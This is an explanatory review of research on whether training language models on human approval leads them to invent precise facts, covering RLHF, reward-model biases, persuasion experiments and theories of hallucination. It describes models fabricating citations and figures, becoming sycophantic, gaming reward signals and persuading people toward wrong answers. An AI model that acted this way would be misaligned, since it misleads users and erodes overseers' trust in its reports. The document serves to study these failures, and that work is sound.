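# Does training language models for human agreement make them invent specific facts?

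## The question, and how approval becomes a training signal

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that turn them into assistants also train them on people's reactions, such as which of two answers a paid reviewer preferred, whether a user clicked a thumbs-up, or how far a conversation moved somebody's opinion. These reactions record approval or agreement and only indirectly reflect whether the answer was true. Some researchers suspect that training on them makes models fill their answers with precise, confident, invented details, such as a statistic nobody measured or a court case that never happened. Others think models would invent such details without this training.

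Suppose someone asks whether a daily walk lowers blood pressure. One answer is that regular walking usually lowers it somewhat, but the amount varies too much between people to give a figure. Another is that it does, by 7.4 points on average, according to a 2019 trial of 1,248 adults who walked 35 minutes a day for six weeks. The second answer is right about walking, but the trial and all its numbers are made up for this example. A rater with a minute for each pair and no medical database open might still choose it, because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. If raters often choose that way, their choices go into the next round of training.

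### The training steps

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained Llama model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments typical of web pages. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.

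The step that uses approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe when they described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r. The training fits those numbers so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a contractor would prefer:

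P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead for A means that A is preferred about 88 percent of the time. If contractors tended to rank answers with made-up trials above honest but vague ones, the reward model will learn to score made-up trials higher. It receives only the text, so it cannot detect that the contractors were wrong.

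In the reinforcement learning itself, the model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Leaving out some technical additions, the quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The number β sets the price of drifting; for InstructGPT it was 0.02. Without the penalty, as *Back to Basics* (2024) explains, the text loses coherence, because the algorithm finds strange strings that happen to score well. The penalty probably does much less against an invented trial in ordinary medical prose. A starting model that has read thousands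 of real trial summaries already gives sentences of that kind a fair probability, so producing more of them costs little.

A reward model can also change what users see without any further training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates n answers to the same prompt, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the resulting drift, on the same scale as the penalty above, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.6 for twelve answers. If a model invents a source in 5 percent of its answers, and the reward model always scores those answers highest, a user shown the best of twelve gets an invented source about 46 percent of the time. When developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, Lambert calls the method rejection sampling.

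RLHF is now one of several training methods. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as math problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How much harm an approval signal can do therefore depends on its weight relative to the others.

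### Who gives the approval, and what they can check

An agreement signal is any training reward based on a real or simulated person's approval, preference, vote, purchase or change of belief. These signals differ in their detection probability, which is the chance that whoever gives the reward notices when a claim is false.

Paid annotators can judge whether an answer is clear and follows the instructions. They can also catch factual errors when they have the source in front of them, as when they compare a summary with its article. Checking a claim about the outside world requires a search, which takes time. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. The contractors had not asked most of the questions themselves, so they also had to guess what the asker wanted. Even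 a perfectly careful comparison doesn't show that the chosen answer is true. As Lambert points out, it is only the better of the answers offered, and all of them may be wrong.

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down know what they wanted and can sometimes test what they got, for example by running code. But a person who asks for a date or a reference usually doesn't know it, and so is poorly placed to spot a false one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in a live product, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end of a chat but not to an earlier clarifying question. Models trained to predict the clicks therefore favored verbose answers over questions. They also picked up the flattery common at the end of chats, and the developers used them to rank candidate answers but not directly in reinforcement learning. OpenAI added a thumbs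 signal to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the sycophancy in check.

Measured belief change is a more direct signal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had British adults rate their agreement with political statements before and after a chat with a model, and compared them with people who had no such chat. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's view, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. The chats averaged nine minutes, which left little time to look things up. A participant who already knows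 the subject may catch a false figure, but for everyone else it can move the rating as much as a true one.

Purchases and votes work in a similar way, with a choice in place of a rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, then trained the models on whichever message the majority of an audience preferred. A real buyer would find out only later whether the product matched the pitch, so a reward recorded at the moment of sale can't reflect that. A voter may never find out whether a campaign statement was true.

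The audience in that study was a language model playing twenty characters. Models that stand in for people are cheap and don't tire, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that training on their judgments may pass on their biases. Their ability to check claims depends on the information and tools their designers give them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials before a simulated juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor had the full evidence record, while the juror was told that any evidence revealed to it might be partial but was always true, so its detection probability is close to zero by design. A model judge with the record or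 a search engine could check the prosecutor's claims.

### What counts as invented detail

Fabricated specificity is precise, checkable-looking detail (a number, name, date, quotation or source) that the model has no adequate basis for. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper, describes a 2024 example in which a commercial model without access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologized when the user objected. The answer would count as fabricated even if the time had been right, because the model had no basis for it.

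Hallucination and sycophancy can both occur without a model inventing specific facts. A hallucination is a plausible false statement from a model, whatever its cause. It can be as vague as "most doctors now advise against walking," which contains no figures. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If a user says that walking has made their tablets unnecessary and the model congratulates them, the reply is sycophantic but contains no invented detail.

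On a widely accepted definition quoted in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a liar disbelieves a statement and intends someone else to believe it, like a car dealer who knows the engine is failing and calls it sound. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so Jones and Bergen define "strategic deception" by behavior. A system deceives strategically if it can produce the truth when instructions or rewards favor it, and selectively produces falsehoods when they favor those. Wei and colleagues separate deception from hallucination by questioning the model about claims it has invented. They call it deception if the model can recognize a claim as unsupported and still uses it, and hallucination if the model accepts the claim as true. DeVilling prefers a third description, which Harry Frankfurt called bullshit: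 speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Fabricated specificity is compatible with all three, which is a reason to define it by the detail and its basis, without assuming anything about the model's inner state.

Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. The same dealer palters by saying that the car started first time every morning last week, without mentioning that it stalls on every hill. A fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will find them all true, so a model that learned to palter would look accurate on most of the measures researchers use.

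Those measures involve three quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the number of fact-checkable claims in an answer or conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. Another is claim accuracy, the share of those claims that a fact-check rates as accurate. The number of false claims follows from both:

false claims = claims made × (1 − claim accuracy)

An answer with 10 claims at 90 percent accuracy contains one false claim on average. An answer with 30 claims contains three at the same accuracy, and 1.5 at 95 percent. A model's claims can therefore become more accurate while its users see more false ones. A rise in false claims may show only that the model makes more claims. If accuracy falls as the number of claims per answer rises, that suggests the added claims are less accurate than the earlier ones, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Even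 then, a false claim is not always fabricated, because the model may have repeated someone else's mistake.

### Three links and a rival explanation

Training for approval leads a model to invent specific facts only if raters reward detail, raters usually fail to notice when the detail is false, and optimization amplifies what they reward enough to change what the model produces. Any of these conditions can fail independently. If raters dislike long, number-filled answers, inventing numbers won't increase the model's reward. If raters check the numbers, they will mark down the invented ones. Even when raters reward false details, a strong drift penalty or a larger reward for correct answers can leave the model's behavior mostly unchanged.

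In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) argues that an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check, and that most training pipelines don't check citations. DeVilling goes further and treats confident fabrication as a structural consequence of RLHF, arguing that raters penalize "I don't know". The paper relies on examples and other people's studies, and doesn't measure the effect of changing the reward. The Tokyo clock fits DeVilling's thesis, but it would fit several others too.

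The main competing explanation is that models invent facts for reasons unrelated to approval. A pretrained model learns what references look like far better than it learns each individual reference, so when it cannot retrieve the right one, it produces the most likely substitute. Naboulsi, citing work by Kalai and colleagues, reports that ordinary training and test scoring can also favor a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. This can happen without human approval, since tests can be scored against an answer key. Invented references remain common in recent models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 35.3 percent of responses from five models first released that year, which had no access to web search. Ignorance and bad incentives could explain that rate equally well.

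The two explanations can both be true. A model may invent facts where its knowledge has gaps, while the reward helps determine whether it fills a gap or admits to it. If ignorance were the only cause, fabrication should depend on how hard a fact is to retrieve, and changing what raters reward should make no difference. As Naboulsi says, proving that the reward causes fabrication requires an experiment that changes the reward during training.

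## Why readers and reward models favour detail they have not checked

Raters might reward detail and fail to notice when it is false, even before anyone trains a model on their choices. Psychologists studied related habits of judgment long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and researchers have since looked for both tendencies in annotators, users and reward models. The evidence that people miss false details is fairly strong. It is less clear whether they like detail for its own sake, and in one careful test, reward models scored vague answers above specific ones.

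### Why a specific claim can seem more believable

Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because the second factor is at most 1. The claim that walking lowers blood pressure and that a 2019 trial of 1,248 adults measured the drop can't be likelier than the claim about walking alone. The losses also add up. If a story contains five details, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a 59 percent chance.

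In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of respondents chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well a description fits what they already have in mind, and use that in place of probability. In another problem, people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake supplies a cause, which makes the flood easier to imagine.

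Critics point out that some readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer is not an error. Fewer people make the error when the question asks how many women out of 100 would fit each description. The fallacy also depends on details that suit the story, so an arbitrary number won't necessarily produce it. A sample size of 1,248 may make it easier to believe that somebody ran a trial, but it doesn't make it easier to picture walking lowering someone's blood pressure.

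Numbers have a different appeal, which Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster examined in 1995 under the name of "graininess." Someone who is asked when a bridge opened can answer with a year, a decade or a century. The coarser answers are safer but less useful. Yaniv and Foster found that people often preferred a narrow range that missed the true value to a wide range that contained it. Their model of this trade-off gives each estimate a penalty:

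penalty = |t − m| / g + α ln g

Here t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range, g its width, and α the weight a person puts on being informed. Suppose walking lowers blood pressure by 4 points. The wrong answer "between 5 and 6" has a penalty of 1.5, while the right answer "between 0 and 20" has a penalty of about 0.3 + 3α. Anyone whose α is above roughly 0.4 will prefer the wrong answer.

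That preference can be sensible, since the wrong answer is only a point or two off and the right one is nearly useless. But a reader who has no idea of the true value, t, can't work out the first term, which penalises error. That reader can compare answers only by width, and an invented exact figure then scores better than any honest range.

People also treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well enough when confident people are usually right. But confidently inventing a fact helps a speaker's credibility only until someone exposes the error. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who was hesitant about some details. Once an error came to light, the confident witness lost more credibility than the one who had been hesitant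 about the point they got wrong.

### What annotators and users reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes from people like those who supply training data. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and instructed the models in some prompts to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

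| Tone requested | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups of answers in exactly the wrong order. They reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so either they seldom did or the searches didn't help. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

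A separate group of annotators scored the same answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This correlation is weaker evidence than the table, because good answers may sound more assertive. The researchers also knew their hypothesis when they did the checking. The five models are long out of date, but the weakness was in the readers, and experiments with later models have found it again.

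Length has a similar effect on trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and they had answered between 50 and 63 percent of the chosen questions correctly. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations expressed more doubt about answers to which the model had assigned a lower probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

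Unlike those two experiments, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had people choose between answers to their own questions. It collected 12,652 of these choices in the spring of 2025 from users of a public website, who typed a question, saw replies from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for one. The team then fitted the formula that turns reward scores into preferences, adding terms for the differences in length and number of citations between the two replies. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for citations. A reply that leads an otherwise equal one by one unit on the study's normalized scale would therefore win about 58 percent of votes if the lead is in length, and 55 percent if it is in citations.

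For about 800 conversations, the team also used a language model to compare each cited page with the sentence that cited it. Citations that supported their sentence had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted their sentence had no significant effect. An irrelevant citation comes close to fabricated specificity, since the page is real but doesn't support the sentence. The simplest explanation for the near-equal coefficients is that most voters didn't open the links. The data are correlational, though, and a reply with many citations may be better researched in other ways that voters noticed.

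*Search Arena* also includes a more direct test of detail. On a companion site for ordinary chat, users compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the team turned off inline citations so that they could not affect the votes. Overall, users favoured the two versions about equally, but on simple factual questions they preferred the one with search. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this preference to its precise data, statistics, dates and names. But details a model has just looked up are more likely to be correct than those it produces from memory, so these voters may have been rewarding accuracy.

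People casting votes of this kind lose nothing if they are wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead paid quiz takers for correct answers. Each quiz had ten questions with two options. On each question, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant paid for successful persuasion, argued for the right or the wrong answer, which the experimenters chose at random. The rules forbade web searches.

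Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5 percent of questions, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was small for right answers (88.6 against 85.1 percent) and larger for wrong ones (45.7 against 35.4 percent). Accuracy was 70.2 percent among people who took the quiz alone and 55.1 percent when Claude argued for wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was also more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, but not when arguing for right ones.

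Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally." In the team's exploratory analysis, this vocabulary accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8, and message length did not reliably explain any of the lead once the analysis included both. The vocabulary result is shaky, because DeepSeek used more of these words than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The analysis counted words without regard to context and did not count facts or figures, so it provides little evidence about whether specific details helped persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which did count checkable claims, found that they were associated with persuasion.

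### What reward models score highly

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found large differences between the preferences of reward models and those of people, even though reward models learn from people's choices. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to weaken it again. This gave pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Four openly available reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

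The reward models gave the longer answer the higher score in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7 percent. The extra words were padding, because Bharadwaj and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to add length and change nothing else. Longer answers from competing models usually say more as well, which may be why voters in *Search Arena* favoured them. If people like added content but dislike padding, a reward model trained on their choices may still learn only that long answers tend to win. When the answers differed in jargon, the reward models scored the more technical version higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, more than twice as often as people chose it.

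The result for vagueness fits least well with the idea that training on approval breeds invented facts. The team compared answers that developed a few specific points with answers of about the same length that touched on many points in general terms. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61 percent of the time, and their scores went against the human majority's choice on more than half of the pairs. One question was about how researchers had studied systems that ask clarifying questions. The human judges chose an answer that explained the shift to particular kinds of model. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer that mentioned objectives, data, applications and challenges but said little about any of them.

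Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because they are harder to disprove. If that is right, the safest way for a model to earn a high score is to avoid checkable claims, and inventing a trial would be a needless risk.

There are reasons not to take the result that far. The vague answers made more claims than the specific ones, so the reward models may have been rewarding coverage, which ten platitudes or ten invented statistics could equally provide. The human judges for these pairs were three of the researchers, answering questions about their own field, and they could recognize real substance more easily than an ordinary annotator could. Most importantly, the pairs varied how specific an answer was but not whether its details were true, so they can't show how a reward model would score the made-up walking trial against an honest refusal to give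 a figure. The preference for vagueness can also change. After further training on examples in which a padded, jargon-filled or vague answer lost, the reward models chose the vague version only 38.5 percent of the time.

Evidence on stated confidence points the other way. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, reported that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. A reward model with both biases would favor broad statements made with high confidence. Whether it would also favor invented numbers depends on what it learned about numbers from its training data, which neither study measured.

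### When a reader catches the error

If readers could learn from experience which models to distrust, a model that confidently invents facts would soon lose its advantage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, without looking anything up. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, that was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of a participant's first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

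When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model's record affected how often it changed their answers. In the fifth conversation, a model that had been right in all four earlier ones changed people's answers 95 percent of the time, and one that had been wrong in all four still did so 61 percent of the time. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the model's record made almost no difference, with figures of 90 and 89 percent.

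Participants felt least sure about those fifth questions. In the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer on questions participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. With feedback, a model with a perfect record talked 67 percent of people out of the right answer, compared with 21 percent for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

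The four experiments offer some evidence that readers may still resist individual false claims, even if they never learn to distrust the source. In an exploratory analysis of 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 percent when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of that gap came from participants who were already confident. The fitted advantage for the truth was about 1 percentage point among those who were 50 percent sure of their answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent sure.

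Jones and colleagues' preregistered tests gave less support. The first experiment showed no advantage for the truth, and false claims did slightly better (82 against 76 percent). The fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and human advisors, found a significant advantage overall. The advantage was large for human advisors (65 against 33 percent) but fell just short of significance for GPT-5 alone (78 against 63 percent). People seem to find it much harder than models do to argue well for something false. A person who asks a question because they don't know the answer is in the low-confidence group, where truth gave the model almost no advantage.

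The quiz experiment is slightly more hopeful. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers held steady. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude on 60.5 percent of questions, down from 72.6 percent. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. Claude's loss resembles what happened to Tenney's overconfident witness, although Liu and colleagues did not assign these episodes at random. It also depended on the quiz takers already knowing enough to see that Claude was wrong.

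Whether people catch a false detail depends mostly on what they already know and whether they learn the truth before judging the answer. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness usually has neither advantage, though a precise answer would be most useful to them.

The kind of detail matters too. A citation is in principle the easiest to check, since the reader only has to follow it, yet voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analyzed, however, models that appealed to authority were less likely to persuade the participant, perhaps because they made these appeals when the participant was already resisting.

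A wrong number inside a correct argument may be the hardest detail to catch. In the fourth experiment, models arguing for the right answer still made a false statement in about 5 percent of conversations, usually by getting one detail wrong. Nearly half of these cases came from a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The model put Mount Everest's height on the shrunken Earth at about 0.15 millimeters, but the correct figure is about 0.04. Its conclusion was still right, so a participant who later learned the correct answer would have had no reason to check the number.

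## How a reward that cannot see errors selects for invented detail

The algebra of training a model on raters' choices shows that if the raters like detail and miss errors, training can make the model produce more false claims, even if the raters don't favor falsehood. It also shows when this effect should be small or reversed.

### What optimization does to a feature nobody scores

RLHF maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training found the exact maximum, the result would be the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

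π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(λ r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is 1/β, where β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and a larger λ means stronger optimization.

Take any feature f that someone could count in an answer, such as its false claims. Its average at a given λ is

E[f] = Σ f π₀ e^(λr) / Σ π₀ e^(λr)

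where the sums run over all possible answers. Differentiating this fraction shows how the average changes as λ rises. The numerator contributes E[f r] and the denominator takes away E[f] E[r], so

dE[f]/dλ = E[f r] − E[f] E[r] = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards. Optimization then makes the feature more common, whatever the reason for the correlation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this reasoning in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs, and proved a similar result for best-of-n selection.

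Now suppose that the reward rises by a for every claim in an answer, true or false, and that each claim has the same chance q of being false. An answer with N claims then has qN false ones on average, and

Cov(false claims, reward) = a q Var(N)

This is positive as long as some answers make more claims than others. Suppose the number of claims per answer from the starting model follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. Optimizing until λa reaches 1.1 raises the mean to 30 and triples the number of false claims, even though the reward gives no bonus for falsehood and the fraction of claims that are true stays the same.

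Accuracy would also fall if the model ran out of things it knows. It could also fall because invented facts make better arguments, since the model can give an invented trial exactly the sample size and result that the answer needs, which a real trial may not have.

Naboulsi built a crude reward of this kind by training a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of fully trained assistants above that of their pretrained versions 86 percent of the time, mainly because the assistants cited more. This shows what a careless evaluator would reward, though no developer is known to have used such a model in training. If a reward model gives vague answers higher scores, as the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did, the covariance between reward and false claims may be negative, in which case the same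 optimization would remove false claims.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Let p be the share of answers that contain an invented source, and Δ the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of the rest. The formula becomes

dp/dλ = p(1 − p)Δ

If Δ stays constant, the odds of an invented source grow by a factor of e^(λΔ). InstructGPT's β of 0.02 corresponds to a λ of 50. If Δ is only 0.1, raters choose the answer with the invented source about 52.5 percent of the time. The odds then grow 148-fold, so a model that invented sources in 5 percent of its answers before training would do so in 89 percent afterward. Real training approximates this only if it runs close to convergence, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of a bias this small.

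The factor p(1 − p) also limits the effect. A model that almost never invents sources leaves very little for optimization to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears where the starting model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. They also show that the direction of the effect can change as optimization gets stronger, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards matter little at first but can eventually outweigh the rest.

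This is a case of over-optimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. It is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) demonstrated it with a fixed reward model in place of human judges. Other models were optimized against an imitation of that reward, and as they moved further from their starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell. The same could easily happen as answers become more detailed, since the first few facts a model gives are often useful and well learned, while later ones are more likely to be guesses.

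### When one more claim pays

A simple model of a single added claim shows where the guesses start to pay. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers. The claim is true with probability p. If it is false, the rater catches it with probability d, the detection probability. A claim that the rater doesn't catch earns g, and one that the rater catches costs c. The rater catches the claim with probability (1 − p)d, so the expected gain from adding it is

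g − (g + c)(1 − p)d

and adding it pays when

(1 − p)d < g / (g + c)

Suppose a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true. It earns 1 point unless the rater catches it as false, in which case it loses 3. The expected gain is 0.72 points if the rater catches 10 percent of false claims and −0.68 if the rater catches 60 percent. It reaches zero at about 36 percent.

These two detection rates are close to those of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers for assertive and cautious answers. The crowdworkers' rates are only a rough guide to d, because they are for whole answers and the crowdworkers and researchers may have flagged different answers. But they suggest that the same doubtful claim could gain reward when stated confidently and lose it when stated hesitantly. Training would then favor the invented detail and the confident tone together.

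With these stakes, if a rater catches fewer than a quarter of false claims, every claim is worth adding, even one that is certainly false. When d is zero, the gain is g for any value of p. The reward is then the same for true and invented claims, so training can push the model toward invention without any intent to deceive on the model's part.

The calculation assumes that raters reward detail, so g is positive. It leaves out raters who wrongly reject true claims. It also leaves out raters who lose trust in a whole answer after finding one error, which would make c larger for an answer full of numbers.

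### Why models guess without human approval

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a separate theory of invented facts that doesn't involve raters. They asked three popular chat models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The models gave three different titles, with three different universities and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All of the titles and years were wrong. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The theory has two parts, one about pretraining and one about the tests that developers use afterwards.

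The pretraining part compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors, such as birthdays with the wrong date. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability, and a statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a cutoff. The cutoff is one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem is

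error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid statements, the right date and "I don't know." The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output and the training text land above the cutoff. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

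Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognize misspelled words and rarely writes them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no way to pick out someone's birthday if the training text never gives it. The model therefore does badly on the test and must also make errors when it writes, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear over and over, and models seldom get them wrong.

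Academic references fit this less well. Authors and publishers mention a paper in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less well than a database would.

A pretrained model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know," but it would then be a bad predictor of text. Later training could teach it to say so only when it should. The second part of the theory explains that this often fails because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"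 and the tenth gave it little.

This kind of scoring favors specific answers as well as guesses. If a question asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" gets no credit even if it is true, while "September 30" might be right and get credit.

A score that counts only correct answers treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than its GPT-5-mini, with 20.6 percent correct against 16.0 percent. However, o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent of the questions and abstained on 2.6 percent, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8 percent and abstained on 63.2 percent. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher.

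Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the question. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 version misprints the second as 2.)

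This rule is the added-claim model with a perfect grader. Setting d = 1, g = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) turns the condition (1 − p)d < g/(g + c) into 1 − p < 1 − t, or p > t. The 3-point cost in the example above corresponds to a threshold of 75 percent, so a perfect grader would make a claim with a 30 percent chance of being true a bad bet. A grader who misses errors lowers the threshold that the model actually faces:

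| Share of false claims the grader catches | The claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 25% | 0% |

Ordinary benchmarks and human raters therefore encourage invention in different ways. A benchmark with an answer key catches every error but sets the penalty c to zero, while a rater may penalize errors heavily but miss most of them. If we only removed human approval from training, or only fixed the benchmarks, the other incentive would remain.

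### Replies and later tests

Small experiments support the pretraining theory fairly well. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that errors rose roughly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its errors, which fits the role of δ in the theorem.

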